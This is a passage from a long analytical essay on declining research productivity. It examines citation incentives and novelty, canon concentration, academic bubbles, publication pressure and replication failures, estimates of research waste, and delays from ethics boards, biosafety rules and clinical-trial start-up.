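The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a scientist could stop exploring even if the available ideas stayed the same. Bhattacharya and Packalen say citations began to carry more weight in the 1970s. By 1983 Eugene Garfield, who had pioneered citation indexes to help scientists find papers, felt obliged to advise administrators on using them responsibly in tenure decisions.

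Giving citations increasing weight in evaluating scientists could make research productivity decline over time, as more of them switch to established topics. The decline would eventually stop, because once most scientists had switched, a higher weight would do little further harm. Breakthroughs might still keep getting rarer for another decade or two as scientists used up the ideas from earlier exploration.

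Bhattacharya and Packalen would keep citation counts and add a score for novelty. In the example, with a 60% weight on citations, a bonus of more than 10 points for trying out a new idea would bring the scientist back to such work. They propose calculating the score by checking how recently each term in a paper entered the literature. Authors could cheat by mentioning new ideas without using them. Bhattacharya and Packalen expect concern for reputation and better software to prevent most of this, which seems optimistic.

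### How novel papers fare

The paper's only statistical test concerns whether a novelty score would add information to citation counts. Bhattacharya and Packalen took 191,354 biomedical papers from 2001, marked the 20% that used the newest ideas, and compared them with the rest by citations up to 2015. Novel papers tended to have more citations, but many had few, so a university that measures only citation impact will miss some novel work. The paper also argues that citation incentives changed scientists' choice of topics and caused stagnation, but the test doesn't show either.

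The positive correlation counts slightly against the theory, since published papers on new ideas are cited more on average. Exploring new ideas could still be a bad bet if many of the projects never reach publication. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite research by Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans, who concluded that the extra impact of innovative papers doesn't make up for the risk of publishing nothing.

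Another possibility is that the citations come too late to help. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. As in their study of ERC applicants, they measured a paper's novelty by the new pairs of journals in its reference list, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of papers had no new pair. The table compares these with "highly novel" papers, the top 1% in each field, after adjusting for field, number of references and team size.

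| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the most-cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Among the least-cited 10%, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Among the most-cited 1%, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the most-cited 1%, counting only citations from the same field | No clear difference |

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first two years, but more likely from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become more likely than others to be among the most cited. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected, 17% lower for the highly novel ones. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers receive in their first two years, so an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject novel work.

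Scientists are usually judged by others in their own field, where the delay was longest. Highly novel papers were less likely to be top cited there for the first seven years, about as long as a young American professor has before a tenure decision. Wang and colleagues' findings thus support a narrower complaint than Bhattacharya and Packalen's. Short citation windows and journal rankings penalise novelty, while a 15-year count rewards it. Even over 15 years, a 57% rise in the odds only raises a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% from about 1% to 1.6%. Because all the papers date from 2001, the study can't show whether the penalty has grown.

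### Large fields and overloaded readers

Scientists might also stick to established work because they can't keep up with anything else. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured progress by turnover in each subject's canon, meaning its most-cited papers, and compared the subject's years with few published papers to its years with many.

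| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers with a disruption index above zero | 49% | 13% |

In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. New papers in these fields were less likely ever to become highly cited, and those that did got there almost at once. An idea that needs a decade to attract attention, like the hot-spring enzyme, would have little chance of becoming highly cited.

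Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of the canon and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas compete with one another, and when too many arrive together, none holds attention long enough to spread.

Fields also get older as they grow, which could produce the same pattern. When Chu and Evans adjusted for subject and the passage of time in their supplementary analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, a little over a third of the difference in the table. They also found that the same authors cited the canon slightly more often when their field was larger, so newcomers with different habits don't fully explain the pattern. They acknowledge that they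 can't rule out other causes.

A field can also progress quickly while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has ranked first every year since 1982, and it describes how to measure the protein in a sample. Biologists who cite it may be using a standard method to study something entirely new. The disruption figures also have the same weaknesses as the index they are based on.

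Later work finds the same concentration. In *The gerontocracy of science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) report that citations across fields are going to a shrinking fraction of papers, and that turnover among the most cited has slowed. The preprint *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) estimates that when the total number of citations doubles, the number of different papers cited rises by only about 73%. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of different words in a text also grows more slowly than its length, even if the author's habits never change.

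Scientists with more papers than they can read would favour established topics even if no university counted citations, and this overload gets worse as the literature grows. A novelty score would do little to relieve it. Chu and Evans suggest that promotion committees reward fewer, deeper papers and that leading journals give more space to work outside the canon.

### Crowding and academic bubbles

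*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) models researchers who can either search for a new topic or work on an existing one. Searching earns no citations, while work on an existing topic earns them whether or not the topic turns out to matter. In the model, when bad news arrives about a topic, society would usually gain if everyone dropped it. But if careers depend heavily on citations, researchers keep working on it, creating an "academic bubble".

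Paying researchers only when a topic succeeds would prevent bubbles, but it would tempt them to rely on other people's efforts and expose them to so much risk that some would do no research at all. Citations act as insurance against that risk, and in some versions of the model the best available contract allows a few bubbles.

Lowery and colleagues tested the model on 857,025 papers about human genes published between 1980 and 2018. They measured each gene's importance to disease using large genetic surveys, which scan the whole genome without favouring well-known genes. Among genes of similar importance, papers on the less-studied half received 0.2 fewer citations a year, or about 7% of the average.

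They also tried to isolate the effect of crowding by comparing genes that have a counterpart in mice, which are easier to study, with genes that don't. This method gives a penalty of 7 to 11 citations for an understudied gene, although the average paper receives fewer than three a year. An estimate that large suggests mouse counterparts raise citations in other ways, perhaps by making better experiments possible. The 7% penalty is more believable, and it is modest.

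Senior researchers and NIH's own staff scientists chose less crowded genes, as the model predicts for people who depend less on citations. Zheng and Hutchins (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, similarly found that NIH grants to universities were better at producing papers and citations, while NIH's in-house research led more effectively to clinical use. But staff scientists also have a research hospital on site, so their incentives may not explain this difference. The result for senior researchers seems to conflict with Packalen's view that younger scientists are more willing to try new ideas, but both may be right, because studying an understudied gene doesn't necessarily involve trying a new idea.

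Some research topics behave like bubbles. Evans and his co-authors tracked 28,504 biomedical subfields and found that those whose ideas had spread little beyond their original circle were more likely to lose popularity suddenly. Cardiac stem cell research collapsed this way, while cancer immunotherapy kept growing.

### Whether citation counting caused the slowdown

Citation counting spread while fields were growing, grant competition was getting tougher and scientists were starting their independent careers later. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite evidence that research choices in biomedicine became more conservative over time, but any of these changes could have caused that trend, and the two agree that competition made matters worse. A stronger test would compare universities or countries that adopted citation-based evaluation at different times, to see whether exploration declined after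 each one adopted it.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because economy-wide research productivity has fallen since the 1930s by Bloom and colleagues' measure, and a change that began in the 1970s can explain only the later part of the decline. Citation counting took off some three decades before the fall in NIH's support for new ideas, which Bhattacharya himself now dates to around 2000, according to ephektikoi's *Summary of Launching a Second Scientific Revolution*, an AI-written summary of a speech he gave in April 2026.

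The theory is even harder to apply to companies. They pay researchers for products rather than citations, yet research productivity fell in chip-making and in most of the listed firms that Bloom and colleagues sampled. Packalen told the Martin Center, a higher-education think tank, that companies will fund "the last mile of the marathon" but have little reason to pay for the early miles, when few runners will finish. On this view, companies depend on universities for exploration and suffer later when it declines. That could well be true of drug companies, but it is less convincing for chips, where the measured decline starts in 1971, before a shortage of academic exploration could have had much effect.

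Packalen also said he would be more willing to believe that a field had run out of important secrets if it had tried many different incentives and research directions for decades and still stagnated. No field is likely to meet that standard soon, so it does little to help policymakers choose between the explanations.

### Bhattacharya at the NIH

Bhattacharya now runs NIH, where he can try out his theory. In the version of the speech published under his name, *Launching a Second Scientific Revolution*, he lists unreliable findings as the first of three great problems in science. The summary gives stagnation as the second, and says he wants funders to back young people with risky ideas and accept that many will fail. He presents NIH's new rules for selecting grants as a step in that direction. *NIH director proposes overhaul of research to boost public trust* (Etzel, 2026) reports that in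 September 2026 he also previewed new funding for early-career scientists.

These measures change who gets grants, but not how universities count citations. Packalen doubted in the interview that more money for young scientists would be enough, because they too need citations to build a career. NIH can't set universities' promotion rules, but it runs PubMed, one of the search engines that the 2020 paper criticised for showing a paper's influence but not its novelty. Bhattacharya has announced a PubMed button that leads readers to replications of a study. Adding a novelty score next to it would be a cheap way to start testing his own proposal.

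## Publishing pressure, unreliable findings and wasted effort

Universities count papers as well as citations, and the pressure to publish can affect how carefully scientists work. Journals prefer positive results (those that support a new hypothesis), and quick, loose methods produce more of these than slow, rigorous ones. Young scientists also need more papers than before. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) reports that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

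### How selection for publication produces false findings

The reliability of a positive result depends on the study's statistical power and its false-positive rate. Power is the chance that the study detects an effect that exists, and it rises with sample size. The false-positive rate is the chance that the study reports an effect when none exists, and scientists conventionally set it at 5%.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true ones. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. If journals publish all 125 positive results, 45 of them, or 36%, are false. In general:

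false share = (1 − b) × α ÷ [(1 − b) × α + b × W]

Here b is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, α is the false-positive rate and W is the power. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Case, per 1,000 hypotheses | b | W | α | True positives | False positives | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Small samples | 10% | 24% | 5% | 24 | 45 | 65% |
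| Flexible analysis | 10% | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| Better hypotheses | 50% | 80% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |

Small samples raise the share of positive findings that are false because they miss more real effects but produce just as many false positives. Flexible analysis means trying several ways of handling the data and reporting the one that gives a positive result. A scientist who measures four or five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever is positive has a false-positive rate of about 20%, even without fabricating any data.

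Readers can't see the problem when null results (findings of no effect) go unpublished. Under the starting assumptions, 875 of the 1,000 tests come out negative. If 20 teams test the same false hypothesis, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result, and readers may never hear about the others. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers from those fields were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis tested were true, studies with 80% power would produce significant results only 80% of the time.

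In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) gave the best-known version of this calculation. He added a term for bias and concluded that for most study designs a claim is more likely to be false than true. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same title, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect but found the proof partly circular, because the model assumes so much bias that no study, however large, can provide strong evidence. The result also depends heavily on b, which nobody can measure accurately. The calculation shows that most claims in a literature could be false, but it doesn't establish that this is true of any particular literature.

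### Laboratories that copy success

Smaldino and McElreath built a model to show that methods can get worse even if every scientist is honest. It has 100 laboratories, each with its own level of effort, e, from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. The model repeats these steps a million times:

1. Each laboratory may start a study. At the initial effort of 75 it does so 63% of the time, and at the minimum effort of 1 it always does.
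2. The laboratory tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. Its false-positive rate is W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e).
3. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
4. One of the older laboratories closes. A new one opens and copies the methods of a laboratory with many publications, sometimes with a small random change.

With power fixed at 80%, the false-positive rate is 5% at the initial effort, so the model starts at the first row of the table, and 67% at minimum effort. The formulas imply that a minimum-effort laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as a careful one, and that 88% of its findings are false. In the simulations, new laboratories kept copying those with the most papers, and effort steadily declined.

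In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, penalties for failed replications did not stop laboratories from reducing their effort. Laboratories earned half a paper's credit for each replication they carried out and lost 100 papers' worth if one of their own findings failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories were never checked, and because they published the most papers, others copied their methods.

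*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, replication temporarily rises to nearly 100% of studies because journals in the model accept every replication, including sloppy ones. Laboratories still reduce their effort and then return to testing new hypotheses, so the main conclusion still holds.

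The conclusion depends on the assumption that laboratories cannot choose better hypotheses. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, modelled laboratories that can put effort into theory to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and found that good science can then spread despite the pressure to publish. This may be because a laboratory that chooses its hypotheses more carefully can also publish more. In the last row of the table, where half the hypotheses are true, 1,000 tests produce 425 positive results instead of 125. Effort spent on theory should help most in fields where theories are strong.

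Smaldino and McElreath's own data don't show methods getting worse. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no trend over time. That is poor, given that statisticians had been urging larger samples since 1962. It fits a model by Higginson and Munafò, described in *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, in which scientists advance their careers fastest by running studies with 10% to 40% power. But the lack of a trend suggests that the incentives had already had their full effect on power by 1960, or that something kept them from reducing it further.

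### What happens when scientists repeat studies

Large replication projects test published findings directly. The table uses the simplest criterion for success, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

| Project | What the teams repeated | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 experiments that three leading journals published in 2008 | 36% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers | 39% of positive effects |
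| Brazilian biomedicine | 45 experiments from papers published between 1998 and 2017 | 20% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE), 2026 | Claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 | 49% |

The cancer project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan a proper replication were public for only 4 of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team completed 50 experiments covering 158 effects, 136 of which were positive in the original papers. The typical effect was 85% smaller in the replication. Because the team chose influential papers and could not finish most of the planned experiments, the 39% figure may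 not apply to cancer research in general.

The Brazilian project randomly sampled experiments from the country's biomedical literature that used one of three common methods: a cell survival test, a PCR measurement of gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories ran 143 replications. A committee that had not seen the results excluded 53 of these, mostly for departing from the protocol, using the wrong unit of analysis or having too few samples. In the remaining 90, the typical difference between treated and untreated groups was 8%, compared with 80% in the original experiments.

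The 20% success rate partly reflects problems in the replications. Measurements varied more than in the original papers, which left some replications with too little statistical power. Among experiments with enough power, the success rate was 26% by the same criterion and 38% by a more lenient one. Findings from senior scientists who had published more papers in the previous five years were somewhat less likely to replicate, as one would expect if pressure to publish lowers quality. But the team tested many possible predictors, so this weak correlation may be due to chance.

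SCORE, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is the broadest test so far. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When repeated, about 40% of papers showed no significant effect, and another 10% showed a significant effect in a different direction. The median correlation between the variables fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Most of the replications had ample power to detect an effect of the original size, so small samples can't explain most of the failures.

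SCORE's replication success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria was used. The criterion with the lowest rate requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error. The one with the highest rate pools the new data with the original data, so the original data count toward a successful replication. A headline such as "half of social science fails to replicate" therefore depends partly on the choice of criterion, although the replications clearly found smaller effects.

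### The 85% estimate of wasted research

The most quoted estimate of research waste comes from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*. They divided medical research into four stages and found that about half of studies failed at each of the last three. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, set out the arithmetic for 100 projects:

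1. Scientists publish 50 of them in full.
2. Of those 50, 25 have reports that are complete and clear enough to use.
3. Of those 25, about 12.5 have no serious, avoidable design flaw.

That leaves 87.5% wasted, which they rounded down to 85%. The figure excludes the first stage, choosing a research question, because the waste there is harder to estimate.

Multiplying the losses assumes that a study's failures at different stages are largely independent. If the same half of studies failed at every stage, the waste would be only 50%. Glasziou and Chalmers reply that their figures for reporting come only from published studies, and that design quality and publication are only modestly correlated. This defence is reasonable, so overlap probably lowers the estimate by much less than it would in the extreme case.

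It is less plausible to assume that a study with any serious fault is worth nothing. If unpublished studies are a total loss but badly reported or badly designed ones keep half their value, the 100 projects yield 50 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 28 projects' worth of knowledge, and the waste falls to 72%. Measurements of trials suggest that partial loss is common. *Avoidable waste of research related to outcome planning and reporting* analysed 291 trials and found that better reporting of outcomes could have prevented waste partly in 43% of them and completely in 12%.

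Later studies often count a trial as wasted if it fails any one of several criteria. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* does this, and it treats an "unclear" risk of bias as a design flaw, so a well-run trial can count as waste because its authors described it badly.

Glasziou and Chalmers suggest that publishing lost trials and repairing poor reports might recover up to 75% of the waste, but their own assumptions imply at most 43%. Even if scientists rescued every unpublished or badly reported study, half of the 100 projects would still have serious design flaws, so waste would fall from 87.5% to 50%. This would still quadruple the number of fully usable studies, perhaps at modest cost, since the research is already complete.

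The evidence comes mainly from clinical trials, and Chalmers and Glasziou assumed that other research is no better. The purpose of a trial is to show doctors and patients whether a treatment works, so an unpublished one fails almost completely. In basic biology, researchers may still use what they learned from an unpublished experiment in their next project.

### The $28 billion estimate

*The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015) estimated that American funders and companies spent about $28 billion a year on irreproducible preclinical research, which is laboratory work on possible treatments before trials in people. The estimate assumes that half of all such research, on which they spent about $56.4 billion a year, is irreproducible.

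Freedman and colleagues got the 50% figure by collecting estimates of how often errors occur, rather than by repeating experiments. The estimates covered four areas: study design, materials such as antibodies and cells, laboratory protocols, and analysis and reporting. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the low estimates imply that 18% of research is irreproducible. If the errors hardly overlap, the high estimates add up to 88.5%. The midpoint is 53.3%, which the team rounded down to 50%.

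This method gives no reason to favor the midpoint over other values in the range of about $10 billion to $50 billion a year. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they found few studies, that the studies defined reproducibility differently, and that some came from clinical research. Their definition of irreproducibility includes any omission that prevents replication, so a correct finding counts as irreproducible if its method is too poorly described to repeat. They also note that spending on irreproducible research is not entirely wasted.

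Preventing the waste would also cost money. Freedman and colleagues suggest that better practices could save $14 billion a year, half the total. They also cite an estimate from clinical research that mandatory quality control adds 15% to 25% to costs. Across all preclinical research, that would add $8.5 billion to $14.1 billion, which could use up the entire saving.

Cheap fixes for specific errors look more promising. NIH spends $3.7 billion a year on research that uses cell lines, and about a quarter of that research apparently uses contaminated or mislabeled cells. Only a third of laboratories normally test their cells, although a test costs about $200. Buying cells from a reputable supplier and testing them every year would take about 0.2% of a typical grant.

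The two estimates should not be added together because both count poor design and poor reporting. In *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, Glasziou and Chalmers (2017) also argue that waste and failed replication are closely connected. Freedman and colleagues say strict oversight has brought irreproducibility in clinical research down to acceptable levels, while Chalmers and Glasziou based their 85% estimate largely on clinical trials. These claims seem to conflict, but both may be right because a trial can produce a reliable result that nobody publishes.

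### Failure as a price of exploration

A failed replication is evidence against a finding, but it doesn't prove the finding false. Suppose scientists repeat all 125 positive results from the first row of the table, with the same power and false-positive rate. They would replicate 64 of the 80 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones. Of the roughly 59 failures, 16, or more than a quarter, would involve true findings. In practice, the second team may also make mistakes or change a condition that turns out to matter. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their agreed protocols in 95% of replications.

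Funders would not want every study to replicate, because scientists could achieve that by testing only what they already know. Stricter standards of evidence also make scientists miss more real effects. In the example, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% without enlarging samples would reduce power to about 50%. The share of published positives that are false would fall from 36% to 8%, but scientists would miss 50 of the 100 true effects instead of 20. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare laboratory research to a diagnostic test for deciding which treatments to try in patients, and point out that nobody knows how often it wrongly rejects a treatment that works.

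This defence works best when scientists treat early findings as leads to check. It is less convincing when others build on them without checking, or when a clearer report or a $200 test would have prevented the error. Companies typically repeat an academic finding before developing a drug from it, and each attempt to repeat one takes 3 to 24 months and costs $500,000 to $2 million.

Unreliable research can explain a decline in research productivity only if reliability has fallen, and there is little evidence that it has. Statistical power in the behavioural sciences was as low in 1960 as in 2011. SCORE found no significant relationship between a paper's year and its chance of replicating, although a gradual change could easily go undetected in a sample of 164 papers over ten years. Smaldino and McElreath report that retractions are increasing, but journals may be catching more errors rather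 than publishing more. On present evidence, unreliability mostly reduces productivity by a steady amount, possibly a large one, rather than causing it to decline over time.

### Reforms and their measured effects

Preregistration requires scientists to publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so readers can see whether they later changed the analysis to get a positive result. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan in advance and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so scientists don't need a positive result to be published there.

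*Open science and modified funding lotteries* cites a study by Allen and Mehler that found far more negative results in registered reports than in the general literature. We would expect this if the format reduces selective publication. But scientists may also choose it for studies they expect to fail, and a higher share of negative results doesn't show that the positive ones are more often true. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to registered reports or standard papers and replicate the findings.

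Preregistration is harder in laboratory biology because researchers often have to adjust a method once work begins. About two thirds of the protocols in the cancer project needed changes after the experiments started. The Brazilian team recommends running a pilot experiment before registering the plan.

Registration also does little if nobody enforces publication. Glasziou and Chalmers based their 50% figure for unpublished studies on registered clinical trials. Reporting guidelines have had a similar problem. More than 100 journals endorsed NIH's principles for reporting preclinical research, but Freedman and colleagues call both compliance with such guidelines and the guidelines' effect on reproducibility disappointing.

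Replication can remove false findings from a literature faster than it changes incentives. In the worked example, 36% of the 125 positive results are false. Repeating all 125 adds only an eighth to the number of studies, and about 3% of the results that succeed a second time are false. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make the same argument in general form in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

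Scientists need to know what others have already done before they choose a study to repeat. Glasziou and Chalmers warn that replication without a systematic search of earlier work can itself be wasteful. Researchers asked investigators from 24 clinical trials whether they had known about the relevant reviews of earlier evidence when they designed their studies, and only 11 had. Scholars also keep citing discredited findings because they don't know that a later study contradicted them. Bhattacharya's planned PubMed button for replications is meant to address this problem.

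## Ethics review, biosafety approval and trial regulation

A scientist with funding, a post and a careful plan may still need permission to start work. An ethics board must approve most research on people, a biosafety committee oversees genetic engineering and work with dangerous microbes, and a drug regulator decides whether a new medicine can be given to patients. These requirements mostly affect medicine and biology, so they can't explain the falling productivity of chip research. Within medicine, it is hard to separate the time that approvals take from the time a disease takes to respond to treatment.

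### Ethics boards

Researchers send the board a study protocol, a consent form, and their plans for recruiting participants and protecting data. The board approves the study, asks for changes or rejects it. In the United States, the board must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and one or two members can approve a low-risk study without a full meeting.

Approval times for identical research can vary widely, as a European study of brain injuries shows. The study was observational, meaning researchers collected scans, blood and medical data but did not assign treatments. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, traced its protocol through 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The median wait for permission to start was 114 days. Boards in Serbia and Romania took one day, while a British hospital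 waited 535 days.

| Route to approval | Hospitals with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 |
| One decision for the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central board, then a brief local check | 15 | 104 |
| Central board, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |

Most countries treated the study as observational, but France and Hungary classed it as interventional. No board rejected it. The reviews had some value, since several boards questioned the consent procedure or asked what would happen to patients' data once the study ended. Second full reviews of the same document came with the longest delays, and it is less clear what patients gained from them.

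Ethics boards can be quick when the study is simple and the paperwork is ready. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a low-risk American study at 14 sites, where board review took an average of 14 days. The sites took 45 days to submit their applications after receiving the documents, and another 30 to start the study after approval. Board review therefore accounted for about a sixth of the total time.

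### The US single-board rule

American hospitals and universities built up thousands of local ethics review boards over about 40 years, and for a long time each board reviewed its own site's part of a shared study. This caused delays and also drew an ethical objection. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial by Jerry Menikoff, who warned that when many boards review one study, responsibility becomes diffuse and participants may face undue risks.

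Since 25 January 2018, NIH has required a single institutional review board for most of the multi-site studies it funds, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). A similar requirement for most federally funded research took effect on 20 January 2020, and NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research* describes exceptions as rare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has proposed its own version in *Institutional Review Boards*.

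The most encouraging evidence predates the rule. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) examined nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012. Sites that used a central board obtained approval in a median of 78 days, compared with 165 for those that used their own. But sites were not randomly assigned to a system, and large teaching hospitals may be both more inclined to use their own boards and slower in general.

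Two later studies give some reason to suspect this. *Outcomes of shared institutional review board* (Martin, Allman and colleagues, 2023) compared approval times in a trial of blood-pressure treatment during pregnancy. The median was 41 days at the 7 sites that shared a board and 56 days at the other 38, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) found that approval took 103 days longer at sites affiliated with major research universities, even though every site in the study relied on one board.

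The rule can fail to save time because local offices keep reviewing studies. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop attended by staff from 47 institutions, ethics boards and government agencies. Most hospitals that hand a study over to an outside board still require an internal submission, and some repeat nearly the whole review. This is partly justified, because a hospital remains legally responsible for research on its premises and has to check that it has the nurses, pharmacy and equipment the study needs. Many hospitals also use the ethics application to start other reviews, such as those for radiation and biosafety, so they can't simply drop it.

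The lead scientist's team now handles communication between the central board and every site, usually without extra staff. For a low-risk study that local boards would each approve within two weeks, coordinating a single review can take more work than it saves. Workshop participants wanted regulators to find out when the single-review rule increases efficiency and to exempt studies where it doesn't. A single board probably saves weeks or months if hospitals accept its decision, but very little time if they repeat the review.

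### Biosafety committees and dangerous pathogens

In the United States, an institution that receives NIH money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee. The scientist tells the committee which organism and genes the project involves and what containment it needs. Much routine work is exempt, or can begin as soon as the scientist notifies the committee. A trial that puts engineered genes into patients needs approval from both this committee and an ethics board. Much less data is available on review times for biosafety committees than for ethics boards.

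Repeated changes to federal rules have been a bigger source of delay for research on dangerous pathogens. The dispute is over gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. For example, a virologist might make a flu virus spread more easily between mammals to learn which natural mutations to watch for, but the resulting virus could start a pandemic.

According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014. The first Trump administration let funding resume in 2017 but had a health department panel review the riskiest experiments, and the Biden administration issued a new framework in 2024. Throughout, critics complained that the rules failed to stop the most dangerous work.

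Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop at which 45 biosafety professionals discussed how to interpret the 2024 framework and why it would be difficult to implement. The government quickly rescinded the framework, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

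The new U.S. policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and restricts certain research abroad. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the definition covers seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easy to check but misses dangerous work on other organisms. Defining danger by outcome covers that work too, but scientists must then predict an experiment's result to know whether they may do it.

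Officials have 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance on how to apply the policy. Until then, research identified as potentially dangerous stays paused, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists an earlier notice, dated 18 June 2025, on terminating or suspending such work. A project suspended then would have been idle for about 17 months by the time the guidance is due, even if officials later judge it safe.

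These rules apply to a small part of biology, so they can't have had much effect on total research output. Long delays are also easier to justify here than for other approvals, because an accident could be catastrophic. But some of the delay in 2025 and 2026 came from the lack of settled rules rather than from reviewing the risks of particular experiments.

### Starting a clinical trial

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing care in hundreds or thousands of patients. Once the regulator and the company have agreed on a protocol, each hospital has to get ethics approval and sign a contract with the company before it can recruit patients, treat them and follow them up.

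In the nine heart trials, the median time from receiving the protocol to enrolling the first patient was 255 days.

| Step | Median days |
|---|---|
| Ethics approval and related documents | 132 |
| Signed contract | 143 |
| Both complete, site allowed to recruit | 171 |
| From permission to recruit to the first patient | 66 |

Ethics approval and contract negotiations overlapped, so the two times should not be added together. The overlap also limits how much time faster approval could save. If approval had been instant, the median site would still have waited about 143 days for its contract, instead of 171 days for both. Hospitals and companies would have to settle contract terms such as payment, liability and the right to publish even without ethics rules. The fastest tenth of sites enrolled a patient in a median of 106 days, which suggests that much of the usual delay is avoidable.

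The benefit of a faster start depends on how long patients must stay in the trial. The table adds 255 days of preparation to follow-up periods of various lengths and excludes recruitment time.

| Follow-up per patient | Preparation as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 28 days | 90% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 3 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 12% |

Administrative reform could therefore transform trials of treatments for acute infections, while barely shortening those for slow diseases.

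### Osteoporosis

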